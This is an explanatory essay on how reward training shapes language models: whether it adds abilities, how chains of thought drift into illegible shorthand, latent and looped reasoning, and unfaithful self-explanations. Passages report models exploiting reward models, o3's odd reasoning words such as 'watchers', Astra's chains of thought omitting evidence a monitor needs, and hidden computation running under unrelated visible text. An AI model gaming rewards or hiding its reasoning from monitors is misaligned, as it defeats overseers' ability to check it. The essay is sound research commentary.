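Reward training can in principle take a model beyond human ability because people need only be able to recognise success, which is often much easier than achieving it. Yudkowsky gives the example of finding prime factors. If a developer wants a model to factor numbers such as 8633, a program can easily check an answer by multiplying 89 by 97. The developer needn't know how to factor anything, and no person has to show the model how.

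But the model also has to succeed occasionally before there is anything to reward. It will sometimes guess right with four-digit numbers, but when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, every attempt will fail, every advantage will be zero, and the model will learn nothing. A group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing a correct one if the model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance if it solves it once in a million.

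AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because it played against itself, so its opponent was always equally weak, and one side won every game. Mathematics does not provide an evenly matched opponent, so a language model usually needs imitation to get its first successes. Developers can then give it harder problems as it improves. Imitation therefore still matters as a starting point for a model trained with rewards, but the model is no longer trained to match its demonstrators.

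The check also has to be hard to exploit. DeepSeek avoided scoring reasoning with neural networks because it had found that models learn to exploit them during long training. For tasks such as writing, which have no simple rule for a right answer, it relied on human-written examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. In the last stage of training R1, it used scores based on predicted preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead the model to exploit them.

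Checks can also be reliable but slow. Tests can show whether a software repair works, but they took so long to run that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks. As a result, R1 was only slightly better at them than the company's earlier model. A developer with more computers can shorten the wait without finding better programmers to copy.

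## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities or bring out old ones?

Reinforcement learning starts from solutions that a base model, trained mostly on human text, already produces occasionally. If it only makes those solutions more frequent, human data still limits what the model can do, and a developer could in principle find that limit by testing the base model thoroughly. But if it also builds solutions that the base model would almost never have produced, the limit can move as training continues, and tests of the base model won't reveal it.

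### Counting at least one success

Researchers usually study this question with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98^256 = 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. A test with one attempt would make the problem seem almost beyond the model's ability.

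The score for a test is the average over its problems, so a trained model can score higher than its base model at k = 1 but lower at large k. Suppose a test has two problems and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero, perhaps because the model now always tries the method that works on the first. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 2%. But the trained model can never score more than 50%, however many attempts it gets, while the base model passes 50% at 35 attempts and reaches 99.4% at 256.

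Nobody knows p in practice, so researchers draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains at least one correct attempt. For example, if one of four attempts is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

### Evidence that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that reward training mainly makes existing solutions more frequent, which researchers call sharpening. For mathematics, the researchers compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and several Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion) with reward-trained versions, on tests ranging from GSM8K to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested programming and questions about images.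 For these, training had started from models already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The reward-trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Programming and image questions showed the same pattern. Making the trained models' output more random didn't close the gap, so their reduced variety explains only part of it.

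Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on:

| Training steps | Solved with one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 steps, the model solved about 43 fewer problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. The effect of shorter training is less clear. Yue and colleagues compared six reward-training algorithms. At 256 attempts, three scored slightly higher than the base model on these problems, and all six did on MATH500, an easier test. No algorithm gained more than about six problems on either test, and one solved about 17 fewer of the 821 problems on the harder test. Yue and colleagues' claim that base models consistently solve more problems when given many attempts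 is therefore too strong, but their results also show little sign of new abilities.

On AIME 2024, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its reward-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, a reward-trained model failed four that its base model had solved and solved one that its base model had not.

They also argue that the base model gives the tokens in the trained model's solutions quite a high probability on average. This is weaker evidence, because the test used only two AIME problems and an average can hide a rare but decisive step. If a 1,000-token solution contains one token that the base model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing, that token adds only about 1.4% to their measure.

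*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns, where training might seem more likely to add new abilities. It compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three such tests, giving the base models a simple prompt and a lenient parser for their commands. The 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 made 128 attempts at each problem in an online shopping task. Post-training raised the share of problems it solved every time from zero to 26%, but also raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%.

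The base model of that size overtook its finished version after about three attempts, while the 4-billion-parameter base model still hadn't overtaken its own after 128. Bigger models may therefore have more solutions to lose in post-training. But the developers of these models haven't fully disclosed their training methods, which can include imitation as well as reward, and Oh and colleagues switched off the finished models' long reasoning for the main comparison, so their results are better evidence about post-training as a whole than about reward training for reasoning.

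Even if reward training only brings out abilities the base model already has, the limit needn't be close to human level. The limit is whatever the base model can do at least once in several hundred attempts, which may be far more than one attempt suggests. Qwen2.5-7B solved 10.2% of the competition problems with one attempt, but 69.1% when given several hundred. A developer who tested the base model only once per problem could badly underestimate what training would bring out.

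### What a large number of attempts measures

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using between 2 and 32 attempts, partly because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer.

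Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, to try to rule out correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one for five of six problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the reward-trained model had at least one for four of six.

At least one of these judgments looks too generous. Yue and colleagues print a solution, as an example of the base model's correct reasoning, to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. The programming results are more reliable on this point, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of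 tests by luck.

Pass@k also becomes less informative as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that in the limit it only counts the problems that a model has any chance of solving, so a one-in-a-billion chance counts as much as a 90% chance. The paper proposes reporting the share of problems that a model solves at least a chosen fraction of the time, such as half.

The value of a rare success depends on whether anyone can recognise it. A patient given 256 different diagnoses, only one of them correct, is no better off than before. But a mathematician with a proof checker can discard 255 failed proofs and keep the one that works, so for tasks like hers, what a model can do in hundreds of attempts is a practical ability.

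### When training adds something

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) is a prominent reply to Yue and colleagues. Its method trains a model for more steps on a wider range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model used for the KL penalty. ProRL argues that this training lets the model solve some problems that the base model couldn't, even with extensive sampling.

More steps alone are probably not enough, since the model that Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps solved fewer problems in 256 attempts as training went on. The variety of tasks or the resets would have to make the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a team that cancelled a long training run because of a test on 30 problems. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 and the reward-trained model solved 19 of the same 20. Cancelling the run may have been a sensible way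 to save money, but the team hadn't tried ProRL's recipe, so the result isn't evidence against that recipe.

This question is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each needing between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with GRPO on problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which excludes most lucky answers.

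On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reward training improved the score with one attempt but not with 128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised the score with 128 attempts both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gains were around 42 percentage points.

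Reward training depended on what the model had seen in pretraining, though. In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining text used a second setting for the problems, such as a school instead of a zoo. If the setting made up 0.1% of the text or less, reward training on it failed. If simple problems in that setting made up 1%, the model learned to solve even the hardest ones there. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the disagreement, because models have already seen so much material like that in standard mathematics and programming tests that reward training has little left to add.

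Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, examined what the new solutions consisted of. They invented a language with rules for replacing one string of letters with another, and pretrained a model on single replacements. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and was rewarded only if that letter was correct. For the harder problems, applying one rule at a time would take more than the 256 tokens the model could write.

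The base model solved none of the 16 problems on each of the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. The reward-trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for instance by turning "bae" straight into "a", a step that never appeared in its pretraining. Because the researchers knew every rule, they could confirm that these shortcuts were valid.

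Training the same model to imitate its own successful attempts improved it faster at first, but the gains then levelled off. A model trained this way copies everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that didn't prevent the success. GRPO also compares successes with failures, so it discourages steps that are more common in failures.

The token limit makes this result somewhat less dramatic. The base model had already learned all the rules, and with more tokens it might have solved some of the harder problems one step at a time. But it lacked a method for doing several steps at once, and gaining one is a useful new ability, much like a child learning to multiply after years of repeated addition. Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar in a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logical circuits in ways it had rarely managed in 1,024 attempts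 before reinforcement learning.

Sharpening old abilities is hard to separate from adding new ones. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its chance of solving it within 256 attempts is only about 1 in 4,000. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95%, it solves the 20-step problem 36% of the time. Training has only sharpened the individual steps, but in practical terms the complete solution is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that practising solvable parts lets a model build complex solutions its base model didn't have.

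Not every kind of problem can be broken down this way. In an experiment described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), reward training mostly made models more reliable at carrying out methods they could already use. Weak planning still stopped them from solving less familiar problems.

When none of a model's attempts at a problem succeed, a few demonstrations can supply the ideas it lacks. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary reward training lowered the average score at 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. In another version, the models first imitated a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then trained on reward, and repeated the cycle twice. This raised the average score by 9.8 points. The new ideas came partly from imitating the teacher,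 which was not human, and reward training made them reliable.

These experiments suggest that human data limits reward training mostly through which component skills it supplies and how often they appear. The limit on what a model can build from those skills is much looser, and it depends on whether developers can find problems that are hard but that the model still solves occasionally.

### Beyond the base model and beyond people

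Whether a model surpasses its base model and whether it surpasses people are separate questions. A small model that learns to chain 15 arithmetic operations has surpassed its base model, but a patient schoolchild can do the same. A model that proves a theorem nobody could prove has surpassed people, but it might only be doing reliably what its base model would have done once in a million attempts.

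Unsolved problems can show that a model has gone beyond people, which most tests can't do because people wrote the answers. In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a test built from questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues these questions, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August and whose solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

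A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A separate program then checked that the proof was for the exact statement given and ran the whole proof through Lean's own checker, so nobody had to trust the model or judge how convincing its argument sounded. People still had to check that each Lean statement matched the original question, so most of the statements came from an existing public library and Bloom reviewed the rest.

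Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, and the total cost was over $220,000.

One of those three was a question that Erdős dated to 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two work, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different sums. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets in which it was about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

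By 29 October 2026, the count had risen to 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page. The page includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, but Epoch AI credits many of them to a set of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

These results followed several others. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in a plane. In August it announced ten more results by Astra, with Lean proofs. None of the results had been peer reviewed when SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on them. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that such models are dramatically changing mathematical research.

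This is strong evidence that a model can produce correct mathematics that no person had written down. A majority vote among its human demonstrators couldn't have supplied a proof that none of them had. It is weaker evidence that Astra is a better mathematician than people, because in the main run Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures, and people had chosen all the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that an open problem can be solved by a small change to known methods, and that experts will need time to judge how new the ideas are. Whether or not the ideas are new, the result is a problem for a plan that relies on a human ceiling, since a new combination of old methods can still do what nobody had managed.

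It is much less clear how much reward training contributed to these results. They could also come from more or better pretraining, or from search at run time. In Epoch AI's test, Astra could work for days, run code, hand tasks to other agents and consult 476,000 mathematics papers. Repeated attempts also mattered, because Astra solved two of its five conjectures in only one of three attempts each, and Lean could identify the successful attempt.

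The companies disclose even less in their announcements. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that AI companies have shared little about how they obtained their most impressive results. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success, but OpenAI didn't disclose how many, what the failures cost, or how much people had guided the model.

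Researchers could test this directly by giving Astra's base model the same tools, budget and conjectures, and counting how many it solves over many attempts. If it solved the same five, reward training would have made existing abilities usable with less compute. If it solved none, training would probably have added something, though more attempts could still change that result. Only OpenAI can run this test on Astra, but outside researchers can run it on models whose base versions are public, as Oh and colleagues did.

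## How does a model's written reasoning come to differ from a person's?

A person who solves the problem about Beth's cookies on paper usually writes steps that someone else could follow. A base model that has learned from such solutions does much the same. Once training scores only the final number, the model's wording can change for several reasons, some of which have little to do with how well it reasons.

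### Why the wording drifts

Suppose people continue one line of Beth's solution with the word "cookies" half the time, but the model's probability for that word has fallen to one in a million. Imitation would correct this quickly, because each human solution with "cookies" in that place would add about 13.8 nats to the training loss, compared with 0.7 when the probability was a half. Outcome-based reward has no such term, so "cookies" could become "units" or "ck", or disappear, without reducing the reward as long as the attempt ends in 6.

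Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that imitation puts a finite limit on how far a model can drift from human language, while a reward for correct answers puts none. They measure drift as a KL divergence between human language and the model, which grows large when the model almost never writes what people commonly write. The proofs only concern what each kind of training permits. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular imitation-trained model could end up further from human language than a reward-trained one, and they cite evidence that reward training tends to settle on solutions close to the model it started from. The lack of a limit therefore doesn't explain drift by itself, and something must also push the model's wording away from human language.

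A length penalty could make a model's written reasoning differ from a person's. Developers sometimes subtract a little reward for each token because long chains of thought are expensive to run. Suppose a model makes eight correct attempts at a problem, four in full sentences (1,000 tokens each) and four in shorthand (400 tokens each). If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, the rewards are 0.90 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.93 and a standard deviation of 0.03. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so each shorthand attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each full-sentence attempt gets −1. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages. Without any penalty, all eight advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from these attempts. Training with the penalty therefore favours shorthand as long as the model can still use it, even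 if a person can't follow it.

Users of Anthropic's Claude models jokingly call a clipped style of this kind "Claudish". In an example that Sullivan and Koller reprint, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether a length penalty produced the style.

Reinforcement learning can also add useless words to a model's reasoning by chance. GRPO reinforces a successful attempt as a whole, so a stray word such as "marinade" between two correct steps becomes more likely too. Over many problems, a useless word should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in its probability should roughly cancel. But they cancel only on average, and a word that happens to appear in more successes for a while becomes more common. A reward for the answer alone has no particular tendency to remove it. Imitation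 would remove it, because people don't write it there. A length penalty would also discourage such words, so it should produce clipped reasoning, whereas chance reinforcement should produce padding.

Sullivan and Koller suggest another cause. Reward training that only sharpens a model's existing solutions keeps their ordinary wording, but when training has to find new solutions, they may come with odd phrasing.

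One test of this used GSM8K and three small base models, each trained five times by imitation and five times by reward. Each solution was cut at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models received only the text before the cut, without the question, and predicted which answer the solution would reach. The easier a solution is to follow, the earlier a reader should be able to predict its answer.

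Llama and Gemma models trained with rewards wrote solutions that were harder to follow than those from models trained by imitation, even when accuracy was similar. Qwen's solutions were almost equally easy to follow after either kind of training. This fits the hypothesis, because the Qwen base model already reached the right answer about 61% of the time and mostly had to learn to stop writing afterwards. Before training, Llama reached the right answer about 8% of the time and Gemma 3%. Separate reward-trained versions of Llama or Gemma were also worse at following one another's solutions than separate imitation-trained versions were, so reward training seems to have changed the solutions differently in each run.

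Three models are too few to settle the question, since Qwen differs from the others in more than how new the task was. It is also hard to distinguish strange language from muddled reasoning with this test. In one example, a reward-trained Llama confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller read this as a shift in what the words mean, but it could just as well be an ordinary mistake by a model that got only 23% of the problems right.

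### Mixed languages and strange words

R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese is probably the best-known case. DeepSeek attributes it to the base model, which had learned from text in both languages, and a check on the final answer doesn't penalize mixing them. When it trained R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. If the target was English, a chain of thought with 90 English words out of 100 would earn 0.9.

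*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of this reward on a model of 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model's language became less consistent as training went on. With it, the language stayed consistent, the mathematics score stayed about the same, and the coding score fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score because people prefer output they can read. The drop might mean that switching languages helps a little with code, or only that adding a second goal weakens training on the first.

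Mixing languages isn't very alien. As Sullivan and Koller point out, bilingual people do it too, and someone who reads both languages could presumably follow much of what R1-Zero wrote. People also helped make its successor, R1, readable. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), human annotators corrected some of R1-Zero's reasoning before DeepSeek trained R1 on it.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose examined 14 reasoning models. Except for the Claude models, whose reasoning stayed readable, they sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave their final answer in clear prose. These passages were more common on harder questions. When Jose made a model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%.

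That seems to show that the unreadable parts were useful. However, when Jose sampled repeated attempts at the same questions, he found no correlation between how readable an attempt was and whether it was right. Both results could hold if removing any large part of a chain of thought does damage, because the remaining text refers to steps that are gone. The unreadable passages may therefore contain real steps, even if their strangeness doesn't help. Jose also considers whether the unreadable text is a hidden code, a side effect of training or leftover tokens with no function, but doesn't decide between these explanations.

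OpenAI's o3 came closer to having its own vocabulary. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) includes excerpts from its chains of thought, in which words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage", "illusions" and "watchers" recur where ordinary English would not use them. Some may have a rough meaning, such as "watchers" for whoever might be checking the work. Others look like the lucky leftovers described above. The word "illusions" also appears in the line "Ear illusions" in a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, which Sullivan and Koller reprint from an evaluation by the research organisation METR. One shared word is very weak evidence, but it would be unsurprising if some habits passed from one model to the next through training data.

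The evidence for current models comes mostly from their developers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recommends scoring legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after researchers had calibrated it against human ratings. Of the three companies reviewed in the paper, only Google DeepMind reports legibility in this form. It describes the reasoning of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Anthropic and OpenAI define and measure legibility differently, so nobody can yet rank the leading models on it.

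OpenAI's Astra differs from earlier models mainly in writing down less of its reasoning. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's chains of thought were generally shorter, were more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out or weakened the evidence that a monitor needed. When OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, Astra could also do many more tasks than earlier models, including ones that require an immediate number as the answer. A model that can do more without writing has less need to write down its steps, and the same is true of people. An expert accountant shows fewer steps than a trainee, which usually worries nobody because she can supply the missing steps when asked. Whether a model's later explanation would be true is a separate question, about faithfulness.

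Newer models' reasoning isn't always stranger than older models'. OpenAI prints three models' reasoning about the same physics problem. GPT-5.5 dropped many small words ("We need answer multiple choice"), and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning ended in little more than a line of symbols, but Astra wrote whole sentences. All three had been told to alternate capital and small letters, so the samples may not show how they normally write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text.

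### Reasoning without words

A model could also stop using words for its intermediate steps. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. Before choosing it, the network holds a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and the token leaves out most of the information in that vector.

Shibo Hao and colleagues tried to keep that information in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, from December 2024. Their method, Coconut, feeds the network's last vector back in as the next input without turning it into a token. They trained GPT-2, a very small model that was already old, on written solutions and replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time. On a logic test that required searching through a web of relations, Coconut got 97% right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. A vector can keep several possible next steps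 open, whereas a written step commits the model to one. But on GSM8K, Coconut got only 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for written reasoning.

Davies and Bearman, whose review runs to October 2026, write that nobody has confirmed that any frontier model reasons this way, though they think competition gives developers a motive to adopt such a design. The nearest case is OpenAI's Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, describes reports that part of it is a "looped transformer", but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

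An ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all language models, passes each token through a stack of layers once before choosing the next token. A looped transformer passes each token through some of those layers several times first. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its stack of 22 layers twice. This makes it work roughly like a 44-layer network without storing twice as many weights.

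Looping is much less drastic than Coconut, because a looped model can still write a chain of thought and read it back. It does more computation between one word and the next, as an ordinary model with more layers would. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, express this difference as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through steps a person can interpret. Suppose a task needs 1,000 operations in strict order. A network that can do 50 of them between words has to write something about 20 times. If looping raises the 50 to 200, the model has to write only about five times, and if looping raises it to 1,000, the model needn't write anything before the answer.

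Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that Astra's depth of computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, looping by itself changes fairly little. The figure would be less reassuring if it counted only the work on a single token. In some looped designs, the late passes over one token can feed the early passes over the next, so a hidden chain of computation can continue across a whole text while the visible text is about something else. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra's design for outsiders to check.

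Several researchers Kahn consulted were worried less about Astra than about other companies following its example and taking looping further, until the reasoning became completely opaque. That seems the right thing to worry about, since a looped design makes extra depth easy to add and Coconut shows that models can reason without words on at least some tasks.

### Where models reason like people

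Reward training can also strengthen human habits. DeepSeek asked three experts for words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and counted them in R1-Zero's output. The words became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. The base model's pretraining text presumably included many examples of people catching their own mistakes, so reward training may have reinforced this habit because it worked.

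An experiment by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, reported in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), supports this reading. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 3, 5, 7 and 8 (7 × 5 − 8 − 3). After the same reward training, the Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model only about 30%.

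Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits of expert human problem solvers: checking a result, going back after a dead end, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already showed these habits before reward training, and Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, the same reward training brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with the habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. Meaningless filler of the same length didn't help, so the benefit came from the habits and not just from having more room to write.

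This is good evidence that some human ways of reasoning are useful to models and not just a style they picked up, but it comes from one arithmetic game and two small models. Gandhi and colleagues also chose the four habits because human experts use them, so the study couldn't have revealed a useful habit that no person has.

Problems that take people longer to solve also tend to produce longer chains of thought in models. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea Gregor de Varda and colleagues compared the number of tokens in a model's chain of thought with people's response times on seven kinds of task, ranging from arithmetic to puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The two measures tended to rise together, both among problems within a task and across the different kinds of task.

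A model and a person can find the same problems hard and still solve them differently. An exhaustive chess program, like a person, needs longer to find a checkmate in five moves than one in two, but it searches in a completely different way. Token counts also don't measure content, so an unreadable chain of thought could match human response times as well as a clear one. The result still counts against the idea that reward training produces a wholly alien reasoner, because such a reasoner might find quite different problems hard.

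*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, also from 2025, compares how models and people organise their reasoning. Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues took 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including breaking a problem into parts, monitoring one's own progress and changing how one represents the problem. They looked for these elements in well over 100,000 model transcripts and in 54 transcripts of people thinking aloud.

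The differences were clearest on loosely defined problems, such as dilemmas with no single right answer. Someone deciding whether to move a sick parent into her home might first ask what kind of decision it is, notice after a while that she has considered only money, and start again. Models more often listed considerations and worked straight through them, even though representing the problem in varied ways and monitoring one's own reasoning were correlated with success on such problems. People's transcripts also contained more abstraction. When Kargupta and colleagues gave models an outline of how successful reasoning was organised, scores on some complex problems rose by more than half. The models could therefore use the missing elements but often didn't without prompting.

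Fifty-four people are a small sample, and talking aloud differs from writing a chain of thought. People also leave out much of what they think, so their transcripts are an imperfect standard. Still, the three studies are compatible, because a model can check its work, backtrack and put its effort into the same problems as a person does while organising the whole task differently. A reader could recognise every step and still wrongly predict what the model will do next.

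### Can people learn a way of thinking that isn't human?

People may still be able to understand a model that reasons differently from them. Chess offers a good test, because AlphaZero didn't learn the game from people. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for ideas that human players lacked, then tried to teach players those ideas.

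Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction in the space of AlphaZero's internal vectors. To find one, they compared the vectors along the continuation AlphaZero chose with those along worse continuations, and looked for a direction that separated the two. Most candidate concepts would be familiar to any strong player or useless for teaching, so the researchers kept a concept only if another network that lacked it could learn it from example positions, and only if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

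Four leading grandmasters then solved a set of positions that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. They had to work out the ideas from the moves, with no explanation in words.

The study had only four players, so some of the improvement could be due to chance or to practice with this kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts they had already taught to a network, so the result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas but doesn't show what share. The players were among the best in the world, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same positions.

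Even so, the study weakens the assumption that only human-like reasoning can be understood. A safety plan could rely on people learning how a system thinks, as well as on building systems that already think as people do. Learning how a system thinks would take much longer than reading a chain of thought. The grandmasters studied an unchanging network playing a fixed game, and they could compare its moves with their own. A language model's private shorthand would be harder to learn because the next version may use a different one. Sullivan and Koller found signs that the shorthand differs even between runs that began with the same base model and training problems.

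## Does the written reasoning show how the answer was reached?

A model's explanation of its reasoning can be easy to follow and still be wrong about how it got the answer. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the computation inside the network and found that the model had used a different method.

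The explanation is legible but not faithful, because it leaves out what produced the answer. Faithfulness depends on the network as well as the text, so reading the text more carefully can't establish it. Researchers have to look inside the network, or change something in the question and check whether the text accounts for the effect on the answer.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

A network's individual units are hard to interpret because each often responds to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute that approximately reproduces the model's internal activity using 30 million "features". Many of these respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. For a given question, the researchers could then map which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

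For 36 + 59, the map shows two calculations running side by side. One combines features for numbers of roughly the right size and estimates the sum at about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither calculation carries a 1, because the rough estimate already covers the tens.

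The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year is 1959 plus the volume number, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding and isn't just active at the same time.

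Conjecture wanted systems that are good at chess for the same reasons people are. Claude is good at addition for partly different reasons, and its explanation doesn't show this. Lindsey and colleagues point out that many people have also memorised the sums of single digits, so the difference is only partial. Other models seem to use unfamiliar methods too. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a clock face with ten hours, nine hours after six is five, which is the last digit of 36 + 59.

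Lindsey and colleagues think the explanation is false because the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its method of adding came from whatever weight changes made its answers more accurate, while its explanation came from simulating the explanations in its training data, where people describe carrying. Pretraining doesn't penalise a mismatch between the two. This complicates plans to keep a model human-like by having it copy people, since copying people produced the misleading explanation here, and leaving out reward training wouldn't fix that.

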